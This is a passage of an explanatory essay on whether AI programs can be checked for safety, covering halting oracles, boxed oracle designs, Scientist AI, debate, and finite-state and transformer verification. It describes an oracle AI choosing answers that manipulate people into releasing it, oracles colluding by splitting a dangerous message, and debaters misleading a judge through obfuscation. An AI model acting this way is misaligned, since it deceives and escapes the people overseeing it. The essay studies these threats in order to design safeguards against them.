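which is only three. It passes all six tests because the protected files among them happen to be the even ones. No formula of one or two characters passes, and no other formula of three does. In use, this program refuses to delete file 8, which is a nuisance, and allows the clerk to delete file 9, which is protected. (These formulas always finish, so the example doesn't need an oracle. In a full programming language the search would.)

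The office could replace the tests with a rule about every request, such as requiring the clerk to reply by a fixed deadline and never delete a file. The oracle can determine with one query whether a program follows this rule, so the search will find one that does if any exists, but may otherwise run forever. However, a program that sends the letter "a" to everybody follows the rule, and it is much shorter than any useful clerk.

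Gaps in a specification therefore matter more in a search than in a check. An engineer who writes a clerk program is trying to make it useful, and a check against an incomplete rule may still catch some of the engineer's mistakes. A search selects programs by the rule alone. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about simple substitutes for harm, which may match our judgement in normal situations but fail once a system optimises for them. Adding a harm check to the search would exclude every program that does harm in the model of the office, but not one that does harm in a way the model leaves out.

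## Could people trust or check the answers of an oracle that is itself an AI?

A halting oracle is correct by definition, but training may leave an oracle AI with aims nobody intended. The AI might then choose an answer for its effect on the reader, whether or not the answer is true.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, escaping from its box would earn it the greatest possible reward, and at least one possible answer would lead people to let it out. An oracle that maximises its reward will give that answer, whatever the question. They propose two designs that would be safe even under these assumptions.

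### A short list of answers

A *low-bandwidth oracle* must pick its answer from a short list, and the designers leave out any answer that could lead to its release. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". For longer answers, the designers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only messages shorter than that.

The list prevents the oracle from escaping, and a reward encourages it to answer accurately. For example, the oracle might have to name which of m companies' shares will do best next week. If its choice ranks rth, the reward is (m − r)/(m − 1), which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst.

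Each reward must depend on only one answer, because an oracle that cared about later rewards could give a series of answers that are harmless one by one but dangerous together. Separate oracles could do the same. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, so that each answer takes ten bits, but only five-bit messages are known to be safe. The office might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain from the escape.

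If the oracle answers that an AI clerk is safe, the office will run the clerk. If the clerk would then release the oracle, "safe" is an escape answer and shouldn't be on the list. But the office can't know this without already knowing what the clerk will do, which is what it wanted to ask the oracle. The design is therefore sound for questions about other AI programs only if the office never runs a program based solely on the oracle's answer.

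### An answer that nobody reads

A *counterfactual oracle* can give answers of any length, but it earns a reward only when nobody reads them. Each answer has a small chance of *erasure*, in which an automatic system hides it from everyone, waits for the real outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle gets no reward and is switched off before people read the answer, so it can't gain any reward by manipulating them.

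Write F for the quantity in question, o for the oracle's answer, and I for a number that is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if not. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where S is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula whose expected value is highest when o is the oracle's true expectation of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². Let F be 1 if a clerk deletes a file within its first million steps and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that the oracle thinks a deletion is 90% likely. If it answers 0.9, its expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Answering 1 would raise the penalty to 0.1, and answering 0.5 would raise it to 0.25.

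Because the oracle is scored only on erased answers, it predicts what will happen if nobody reads its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Making a prediction public changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the public prediction was 6. The network's error on unread predictions fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not.

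The clerk that reads a notice and then does the opposite would cause the same trouble. A counterfactual oracle would predict what this clerk does when the notice is blank, and the prediction could become false once the office posted it. A program with a fixed input doesn't cause this problem, because whether it stops doesn't depend on who has read the oracle's answer.

The design also requires that, after an erasure, the office not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might foresee this and predict a world in which people act on the second one's answer. The scoring system must also be secure, which is a hard requirement to meet here because scoring a prediction about a clerk normally means running the clerk.

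### Scoring "it never stops"

Both designs reward the oracle after the outcome is known. If the oracle answers that a program will stop, and it does, the scoring system sees it happen. If the oracle answers that the program will never stop, no observation ever confirms this. The scoring system has to do something about programs that are still running, and each of the obvious policies changes the question:

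- **Set a deadline.** If the system counts every program still running after a million steps as one that never stops, the oracle earns most by predicting whether the program stops within a million steps.
- **Leave unfinished cases unscored.** Every scored program is then one that stopped, so the oracle does best by always answering that the program is certain to stop.
- **Accept proofs.** The system could also score a case when someone proves that the program runs for ever. But some programs run for ever without anyone being able to prove it, and on those the oracle has no incentive to be right.

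An office might train the oracle on questions whose answers the office can score, and hope that the oracle will be as accurate on other questions. It may be, but the argument from incentives gives no reason to expect that.

### The Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, hopes to train an oracle that never acquires aims. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed the system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Its core is a *Predictor*, which takes a question about the world and returns a probability. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally that training is unlikely to make the Predictor dangerous.

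The training data separate facts from claims. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed computations and proved statements count as facts. Running a program can therefore establish as a fact that it stopped after 312 steps, but establishing that a program never stops requires a proof. Nearly everything else enters as a record that somebody said something, such as "The supplier's manual states that the clerk never deletes a file." This record is true even if the manual is wrong. The Predictor has to estimate separately whether the clerk deletes files, by looking for the best explanation of all the records. This is meant to let it learn from human writing without learning to imitate the writers.

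The Predictor's target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that result from updating a broad prior on the whole dataset. The training objective, or loss, is zero if the Predictor matches the posterior exactly and positive otherwise. Training must never reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people receive its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence invariance*. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but training does not reward it for causing them.

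Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, and the accuracy claims are about the limit as computing power grows without bound. That is a weak guarantee for halting questions, because the simple guessing procedures of the limit lemma also eventually settle on the right answer.

### The theorem about dangerous Predictors

Real training stops before it reaches the posterior, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous Predictor on the way. They place a guardrail around the Predictor, which withholds an answer if the Predictor itself estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of some specified harm too far. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, even behind this guardrail, would raise the odds of that harm by more than a set limit. The argument then has four steps:

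1. Sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their loss.
2. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the Predictor's internal numbers are random.
3. Assume that training never multiplies the dangerous fraction of a band by more than some number C.
4. Whatever band the Predictor is in, its chance of being dangerous is then at most C × R, so this is also a limit on the overall chance.

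If R were one in a trillion and C were a million, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines. The main question is whether R and C are small.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and it would have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of 100 users to harm them all. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of Predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C to be modest because training has no signal that points towards harm.

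The figure is only an illustration, and independence is a doubtful assumption, since a single fault can cause thousands of matching errors. The guardrail compares the estimated odds of harm with and without a release. If a Predictor answered every question with the same number, the guardrail would find no difference and approve everything. Such a Predictor would have a high loss, so training should move away from it. But R is the largest fraction in *any* band, including those with high loss, so such faults could make the bound useless unless they are rare in high-loss bands too.

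LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the result, describes the chance of a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions, but the theorem gives no figure. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute R or C. Testers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but finding none would not prove it. Bengio and colleagues also haven't specified an algorithm for labelling the data. They measure harm by the posterior's estimates, so their measure leaves out any danger for which there is no sign in the data.

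Their argument leaves out misuse, honest mistakes, questions designed to mislead the Predictor, and agents built on top of it. The mistakes and misleading questions matter most to an office that wants to vet programs. A single wrong answer of "never" from the Predictor can lose a file, and anyone who wants a harmful clerk approved will try to write one that the Predictor misjudges.

In the complete system, a second component proposes hypotheses and arguments, and the Predictor judges them. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues compare this to the old practice of pairing a powerful but untrusted *prover* with a limited but trustworthy *verifier*. The Predictor, which acts as the verifier, is a large neural network, so people would still have to trust its training. For some questions about programs, the verifier can be a short program that people can read.

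### Answers that come with evidence

If an oracle AI reports that a clerk will delete a file, it can also name the request and the step at which the deletion occurs. An inspector can then check the report by simulating the clerk up to that step in a sealed copy of the office. The request and the step number are a certificate, and a false certificate fails the check whatever the oracle's motives. Anyone can likewise confirm that a program stops by running it, although the wait may be impractically long.

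To certify that a program never stops, the oracle has to supply a proof, for example one based on an invariant. A proof checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines and the axioms. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis certifies that the Riemann machine never stops, and people can accept it without trusting Claude.

A long proof is also a long message, which the low-bandwidth design does not allow. The office can have both protections if the proof checker alone reads the proof and people see only "valid" or "invalid".

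Some programs run for ever but have no such certificate. Kang and Kim's point about safety proofs also applies here. If a fixed, consistent proof system can follow a computation step by step, and a program can check its proofs, then some true claims that a program never stops have no proof in that system. Otherwise a program could confirm every program that runs for ever by searching through all possible proofs, and no program can do that.

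A stronger formal system may supply the missing proof, but it will lack other proofs. The inspector also has to believe its additional axioms. If the oracle suggested them, the inspector must again trust the oracle.

### Questioning a prover

An inspector who can ask questions may be able to check more than one who only reads certificates in the same amount of time. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP\*=RE*, illustrate this with two networks of dots and lines. A prover wants to convince a verifier that the networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. Nobody knows how to write a short certificate for this in every case, but a short conversation is enough:

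1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two networks at random and shuffles its labels.
2. The verifier shows the result to the prover and asks which network it came from.
3. If the networks really are different, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no clue, and the prover is right only half the time.

After 20 correct answers in a row, the chance that the prover was only guessing is less than one in a million.

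The class of problems that a verifier can settle in this way is called IP. The verifier must be fast, so its running time can be at most some fixed power of the length of the question. A well-known theorem states that IP equals PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. One such problem is whether a clerk with a modest fixed memory will ever delete a file on a given request. An untrusted prover could therefore convince a fast verifier that the clerk will never delete the file, even if the clerk's run is far too long to simulate.

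The theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier that accepts a tiny chance of error and makes random choices the prover can't foresee. An ordinary program can solve every problem in PSPACE if given enough time, so a single prover of this kind cannot help with the halting problem in general.

### Debate between two AIs

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems compete to convince a judge. Each gives an answer, then they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

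Suppose the two systems are Alice and Bob, and Alice has stated exactly what a clerk's memory will contain after 1,048,576 steps, including a mark that shows whether the clerk has deleted a file. If Bob disagrees, Alice must state the contents at the halfway point, and Bob must choose the half that contains the error. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after 20 rounds a single step remains, which the judge checks. If Alice lied about the end, at least one half is wrong in every round and Bob can choose it, but if she told the truth throughout, there is no error for him to find. A run of 10³⁰ steps would take only about 100 rounds.

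Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play, a debate before a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to look at only a small part of the debate, and that part grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

An endless run has no halfway point, but a debate could in principle still settle questions about it if the judge had unlimited time. Suppose Alice claims that the clerk answers every request. Bob names a request he says it won't answer, Alice names the step at which it replies, and the judge simulates the clerk up to that step. The moves follow the "for every" and "there exists" clauses of the arithmetical hierarchy, so perfect players could settle questions that even a halting oracle can't always decide. But no program can always find the winning moves. If Alice claims that the clerk never deletes a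 file and an imperfect Bob can't name a request that makes it do so, the judge learns only that Bob didn't find one.

Even in a finite debate, both systems may lack the computing power to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how Alice can split a problem into many parts so that exactly one of the answers is wrong and neither side can feasibly tell which. Bob then knows the argument has a flaw but can't point to it. The paper's suggested remedy is for Bob to give probabilities for the parts instead of solving them. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), this method handles a broader class of problems than an earlier one for debaters with limited computing power, but it relies on a condition called stability.

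Randomness causes another problem, which matters here because clerks built on language models choose their words partly by chance. Alice could invent a run in which every step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues avoid this in theory by fixing all the random choices as part of the question, but they doubt that real systems could learn to debate that way. The debaters must also not collude.

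A program can judge a single computing step. Less formal questions may need a person or a weaker AI as the judge, and the evidence on how well that works is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate improved people's judgements in five experiments with 507 people, but finds no comparable gains for weaker language models in most settings. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can mislead a human judge by how it frames true evidence.

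### Two provers who share entanglement

A verifier can learn more from two provers who can't communicate, much as a detective can from suspects in separate rooms. The provers may also share *entanglement*, a link between quantum systems that can make measurements on them agree in ways that no plan made beforehand could achieve. Ji and colleagues' theorem, MIP\* = RE, shows that provers who share entanglement can convince a fast verifier of any true "yes" answer to a semi-decidable question, including "Does this program stop?"

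The proof turns each program into a game. The verifier sends each prover one question, receives one answer from each, and decides whether they have won. If the program stops, the provers have a strategy that always wins, but if it runs forever, no strategy wins more than half the time. The provers would then win all of ten separate games less than once in a thousand tries.

To build the game, Ji and colleagues start with a series of simple games in which the provers can always win game n if the program stops within n steps. They then compress the series so that the new game n covers 2ⁿ steps but gives the verifier little more to do. Compressing repeatedly would cover longer and longer runs. A self-referential construction, like a program that contains its own text, produces a single game that covers runs of every length.

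The verifier's work depends on the length of the program's text, not on how long the program runs, so the verifier doesn't have to wait for the program to stop. The provers need more entanglement the longer the program takes to stop. The theorem assumes that they have unlimited computing power and unlimited perfect entanglement, and that they are completely separated during the game. Even then, the verifier isn't a halting oracle, because if the provers lose, the program may run forever or they may have lost on purpose.

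Changing the mathematical description of entanglement reverses the result. Ji and colleagues give each prover a separate quantum system to measure. In the *commuting-operator* model, both provers measure one shared system, and the only requirement is that the order of their measurements makes no difference. *MIPco=coRE* (Lin, 2025) proves that under this model the verifier can check claims that a program never stops, but not claims that it stops. In theory, an experiment could show that describing nature requires the commuting-operator model, but the known game for this has around 10²⁰ possible questions and answers, far too many to be practical.

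## Do the limits disappear for finite programs and programs that must halt?

The undecidability proofs assume a machine with unlimited memory. A real AI program runs on a computer with fixed memory, so an Oracle AI with a larger computer could in principle decide everything the program will do. In practice, this may take far longer than anyone can wait.

### A machine with finite memory

A complete record of the clerk's computer at one moment would cover everything that affects what happens next, such as the memory, the disk and the point it has reached in its program. If this record takes up n bits, the computer has 2ⁿ possible *states*. Each state determines the next if the clerk already has its request, receives nothing further from outside and makes no random choices. After 2ⁿ steps, the clerk has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, because there are no new states left. In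 the second case, it will repeat the same loop for ever.

So the inspector can simulate the clerk for 2ⁿ steps, and if the clerk hasn't deleted a file by then, it never will. The inspector can also check whether the loop includes a deletion. If it does, the clerk will keep deleting files for ever, and otherwise the deletions will eventually stop. For machines with unlimited memory, even a halting oracle can't always decide whether the deletions will stop.

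If new requests keep arriving, or the clerk tosses coins, a state may have several possible successors. The inspector can then draw an arrow from each state to every state that might follow it, and look for a path from the starting state to a deletion. This search also ends, because there are finitely many states. Even the clerk that searches for twin primes is predictable on a real computer, because its numbers eventually outgrow the memory and it must then stop or go back to smaller numbers.

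The contrary clerk, which does the opposite of what a checker predicts, has to contain the checker. The checker described here needs n bits to hold the clerk's state and about n more to count to 2ⁿ, so it doesn't fit inside an n-bit clerk.

The checker needs only about twice the clerk's memory, but far more time. A clerk with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 possible states. With 80 bits it has about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and a checker that examined a billion states a second would need up to 38 million years. One gigabyte is eight billion bits, and the number of states it allows has 2.4 billion digits.

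### Programs built to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no program can judge every possible AI. They propose building AI systems so that every run is certain to end. They assume that a *judge* program can decide from an input and the system's output whether the output is acceptable.

A simple neural network passes its input through a fixed series of layers, so it always finishes after the same number of operations. If the input is L bits long, the inspector can run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and submit each output to the judge. Melo and colleagues call this problem decidable but intractable. They also suggest two methods that need less computation. One is to build large systems from parts and operations already proved acceptable. The other is to run the judge on every output and replace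 any it rejects with a harmless one. The second method requires the system to halt, because the judge can't check an output until the system produces it.

An earlier version of the work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), explains how easily the guarantee can be lost. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time until it produces a special end marker, which might never come, so developers set a maximum number of tokens. But an AI agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which can run forever even if every call ends. A counter for the whole run prevents this by eventually forcing the agent into one of a few final states. Melo and colleagues suggest about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine each one.

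The counter would also have to keep its count across restarts. If the office switches its clerk off every evening and the clerk reads the previous day's notes each morning, the clerk is back in an outer loop.

The 2024 version suggests a limit such as 2⁸⁰ on the total amount of computation, compared with the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states that one megabit of memory allows. Even 2⁸⁰ states are too many to check exhaustively, since a million computers, each checking a billion states a second, would need 38 years.

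### Halting is not enough

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always halts may still behave badly, and claim only that halting makes its behaviour decidable. But halting alone is not enough for that, because a clerk that always halts can still be unpredictable if its requests can be any length.

A modified version of the clerk from the discussion of deadlines shows this. On a request of n symbols, the clerk still simulates a program T for n steps, but if T stops within those steps, it deletes a file instead of looping forever. The clerk now halts on every request, but whether any request leads to a deletion depends on whether T ever stops, and no program can decide that for every T.

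The neural networks in the proposal avoid this problem because their inputs have a fixed size. A counter with a fixed maximum also avoids it, because it limits how much of a request the clerk can read. If the maximum rises with the length of the request, the problem remains, even though the clerk still always halts.

### One computer or every computer?

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that restricting AI to finite machines does not remove the difficulty. He concedes that an exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe. But he argues that a general AI needs a guarantee for every finite configuration in which it might run, and Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem rules out a method for providing one.

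Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns statements in *first-order logic*, which combines facts about objects using "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there exists". It shows that no program can confirm every statement that is true in all finite structures. For any program T, we can write a statement that describes a complete run of T:

1. The moments of the run and the squares of the tape each come in a definite order.
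2. At the first moment, the tape holds the input.
3. What happens at each moment follows from the moment before, according to T's table of instructions.
4. At some moment, T stops.

A large enough finite grid of moments and squares fits this description if T stops, but no finite grid does if T never stops. The statement "this description is false" is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when T runs for ever, and no program can confirm every such case.

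The same can happen with a clerk that uses all the available memory to simulate T, deletes a file if T stops, and sends a reply if the memory runs out. The inspector can work out what this clerk will do on any particular computer, but no general method can confirm that such a clerk is safe on computers of every size. A halting oracle could settle this with one query about a program that tests the clerk with more and more memory and halts only if it finds a deletion.

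The office doesn't need this guarantee if it only wants to know what the clerk will do on one computer. A company that sells the clerk to customers with computers of every size might want the guarantee, but it could instead give the clerk a fixed memory limit and check the clerk once.

Gumbau Mezquita demands more because a general AI may modify itself and end up in a configuration that nobody has checked. But a program that rewrites itself on a particular computer only changes the contents of that computer's memory. The 2ⁿ states already include every version of the program that could fit there, so an exhaustive check covers all of them. The argument is stronger if the AI can copy itself to other machines or acquire new hardware. Even then, checking the first computer alone would show whether the AI can ever send its code out of it.

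### Programs that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also proves a theorem about self-modifying programs with unlimited memory. An *update* is a fixed procedure that turns the text of any program into the text of its next version. The theorem assumes that what the new version computes depends only on what the old one computed, that a program that never answers breaks the safety rule both before and after the update, and that the update turns at least one program that obeys the rule into one that breaks it. Under these assumptions, no program can decide, for every program, whether the update changes its status as safe or unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem, because keeping the same status is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack.

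Lasting safety can sometimes be certified for a system whose behaviour keeps changing, although Gumbau Mezquita concludes that the behaviour must have stopped changing first. Suppose the rule is that every request gets a reply and no reply is the word "stop", and each update adds a "p" to the end of every reply. These updates meet the theorem's conditions, because a program that always replies "sto" obeys the rule now and will break it after one update. But a program that starts out replying "received" changes its behaviour with every update and will never reply "stop", because its replies will always begin with "received". The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, which isn't needed to certify this one.

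Another of his results concerns repeated testing, in which the testers try requests 0 to t at stage t. At each stage, the clerk handles those requests correctly and mishandles all the others, so it passes every test but is never safe. It can do this because it has the test plan in advance. A tester who chose a few much larger requests at random would expose it immediately.

Gumbau Mezquita notes that his theorem about updates may not apply if designers limit a system to a small, fixed set of changes to itself. They can also stop the system after each change and check the new version before it runs again, but he points out that this doesn't get around the theorem, because nothing guarantees in general that the check will be right.

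### Who checks the checker?

Suppose the office uses a second AI to check its first. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor weaker than the AI it checks will have blind spots, which a harmful change could exploit. A supervisor without blind spots must be able to represent anything the first AI might do. It would then be a general, self-modifying AI too and need its own supervisor, so the last supervisor in any such chain would always be unchecked. Melo and colleagues make a similar point about finite computers: checking one takes a much larger computer, which would need a still larger one to check it.

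Neither argument accounts for a checker that is simple and never changes. The finite-memory checker described above only simulates, counts and compares. It may need a huge memory, but its program could fit on a page, and people can prove the program correct without going through all its states. The same is true of a proof checker. A chain of supervisors can therefore end with a program that people understand.

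The problem remains if every supervisor is a trained AI that relies on its own judgement, because nobody can prove such a system correct by reading a page of code. People then have to choose between a slow checker they can trust and a fast one they can't fully check.

### How hard is a decidable question?

Complexity theory sorts decidable problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the length of the question, n. In the table, *polynomial* means at most a fixed power of n, such as n³, and *exponential* means at most 2 raised to such a power.

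| Class | Problems for which a program can |
|---|---|
| P | find the answer in polynomial time |
| NP | check a certificate for any "yes" in polynomial time |
| PSPACE | find the answer with polynomial memory |
| NEXPTIME | check a certificate for any "yes" in exponential time |
| EXPSPACE | find the answer with exponential memory |

Each class contains all those above it. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Deciding whether a given clerk with n bits of memory will ever delete a file is PSPACE-complete.

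Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, so a fast method for these problems could still exist. But mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a problem that is hard for either class.

### What can a transformer compute?

Current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* lets every position gather information from other positions. The model then produces a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Its written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, consists of tokens it produces before the answer.

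Without written reasoning, a transformer computes through only a fixed number of layers, and it probably can't carry out many simple programs. With unlimited written reasoning, it can imitate any Turing machine, which makes it *Turing-complete*, according to results surveyed in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). The transformer has no tape, so it writes down each step of the machine's run as tokens. To find the symbol the machine is reading, it adds up all the earlier moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what the machine wrote.

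The halting problem for these idealised transformers is therefore undecidable. But Kolaitis and Sengupta note that a real model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take into account, is limited, for example to 256,000 tokens. If there are 100,000 different tokens, the window can hold at most about 10¹²⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ different texts. A model that sees only this window and always picks the most likely next token must therefore eventually stop or repeat itself. If the model can also save files and read them later, its state includes the contents of the disk as well as the window.

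### Searching for the dangerous request

Some transformers only classify text. The office might train one to read each request and output 1 for "delete" and 0 for "reply". It always halts, and the inspector wants to know whether any request makes it output 1.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that this question is undecidable for a class of transformers that theorists often study, whose calculations can be as precise as necessary. It stays undecidable even if the number of bits used for each calculation grows only with the logarithm of the request's length. As with the clerk that simulates T for n steps, halting on every request doesn't make the question decidable.

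Their proof uses a *tiling problem*, in which the task is to decide whether square tiles of certain types can fill a grid so that neighbouring edges match. A tiling can encode the run of a Turing machine, with each row of tiles recording one moment. The request contains a proposed tiling, and the transformer outputs 1 if all the tiles match. The transformer only has to check this record, without finding the tiling or running the machine itself. The difficult part is finding out whether a valid record exists.

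Real computers use a fixed number of bits for each number, such as 16 or 32. Sälzer and colleagues prove that the question is then decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard if the network may encode token positions in any way. They also prove that the question is in NEXPTIME for networks whose position codes repeat at regular intervals, as is common in practice. Limited precision has roughly the same effect as a limit on the length of the request.

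The office can also set such a limit directly. A dangerous request is then its own certificate, because the inspector can check it by running the network on it. If the question writes the limit as a row of marks, one for each token, the problem is NP-complete for the networks in the undecidability proof. If it writes the limit in binary, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, because the certificate can then be exponentially longer than the question. For example, 20 binary digits are enough to allow a request of a million tokens.

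### Small networks that count very high

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, prove an even stronger result for transformers whose attention always picks exactly one position. Deciding whether such a network accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete. So is deciding whether two such networks accept exactly the same texts, a check the office might want to make before replacing one classifier with another.

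This is because a small network can check a very long count. In one example from Bergsträßer and colleagues, a text must contain the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, separated by # signs. At each #, attention finds the previous #, and the network checks that the number has gone up by 1. The network needs to handle only four-digit numbers, but it accepts no text with fewer than sixteen of them. By stacking such counts in rows, they construct networks that accept some text, but none with fewer than 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. The network's size grows only polynomially with n. For n = 10, the shortest accepted text has more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols.

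Nobody could send the office a request that long. A context window of 256,000 tokens means the inspector only has to rule out dangerous requests that fit in it, which excludes the extreme cases in the proof. But there are still far too many requests to try one by one, so the inspector needs a method that covers many at once.

Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't encode such large counters and may therefore be easier to verify. They say the evidence is mixed on whether ordinary training can produce such compact networks.

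### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems found a faster algorithm for *3-SAT*, a problem closely related to checking programs. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". A question about what a clerk can do in its first thousand steps can be written in this form. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c greater than zero.

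OpenAI published a refutation on 26 October. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post about the result, gives the new running time. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is 2 raised to a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n)

For large enough n, this exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts the hypothesis. An internal Claude model had independently found such an algorithm on 16 October, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies' results have proofs in Lean.

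Many results about the minimum time needed to solve a problem assumed ETH. For example, researchers used it to argue that finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people takes exponential time. Those arguments no longer work, although some of their conclusions may still be true.

The undecidability results and the hardness results for transformers don't depend on ETH. Reductions prove NEXPTIME-hardness and EXPSPACE-hardness, and the proof that such problems lie outside P makes no unproved assumption. The refutation gives a slightly faster general method for problems in NEXPTIME, but the time is still 2 raised to an exponential. 3-SAT is still NP-complete, and the P versus NP question was still open in December 2026 (Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026).

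The new algorithm also exposes a mistake in Gumbau Mezquita's argument about fixed finite systems. He states that if P differs from PSPACE, some safety questions about such systems have no sub-exponential procedure. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and many slower procedures are still sub-exponential. For example, 3-SAT may well be outside P, yet it now has a sub-exponential algorithm.

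The discovery has no direct effect on practical checking. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's fastest version still tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with nearly 40,000 digits. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the method that existing 3-SAT programs use, which derives a new condition from each dead end. These programs often solve large practical problems even though the worst cases are hard.

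### Verifying real networks

Neural-network verification tries to prove that a network satisfies a precise condition on every input in some range. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) points out that nobody can write down exactly which pictures show a dog, and that if we could, we probably wouldn't need the network. But we can state that a small change to a picture must not completely change its label, or that a loan decision must not depend on certain personal details.

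One of Bollig's examples takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and returns the larger. It uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

To prove this for all inputs, we only have to check four cases, depending on which of the two numbers is larger and whether x₂ is negative. In each case, every ReLU either returns its input unchanged or returns 0, so the output becomes a simple formula. For example, if x₁ is larger and x₂ is positive, the output is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ − 0, which is x₁.

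Bollig then gives a network with the same structure but less tidy weights. Its output is 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9. An engineer might guess that it returns a number slightly above the larger input. However, if x₂ is larger than x₁ and both are positive, its formula works out as

output = 0.9972x₂ − 0.0048x₁ + 0.07

If x₁ is 4, the output is therefore less than x₂ whenever x₂ is above about 18. Bollig's third test, with inputs 4 and 93, gives 92.79. The case-by-case check finds all such failures at once, including those that no test hits.

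The number of cases can double with every ReLU. A network with 300 of them may have 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification tools reduce the number by calculating bounds on each ReLU's input. If the input can't be negative, that ReLU needs only one case. But scale remains a serious problem, because neural networks can have millions of parameters and large language models have many billions.

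Bergsträßer and colleagues report substantial progress over the past decade in verifying *feed-forward* networks, which pass a fixed-size input through their layers once. Researchers compare their tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Transformers, in contrast, "remain largely out of reach". Sälzer and colleagues found that the existing verification methods for transformers were all incomplete, meaning they may fail to approve a network that satisfies the condition.

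These methods look for accidental failures, but a network's maker may also have planted one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, even someone who has the whole network cannot efficiently find some hidden behaviours by inspecting it.

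## How well do existing tools and language models judge real programs?

Tools called *termination analysers* try to work out whether a program will stop. They succeed on many real programs without contradicting the halting theorem, because they may return "unknown" when they can't find an answer.

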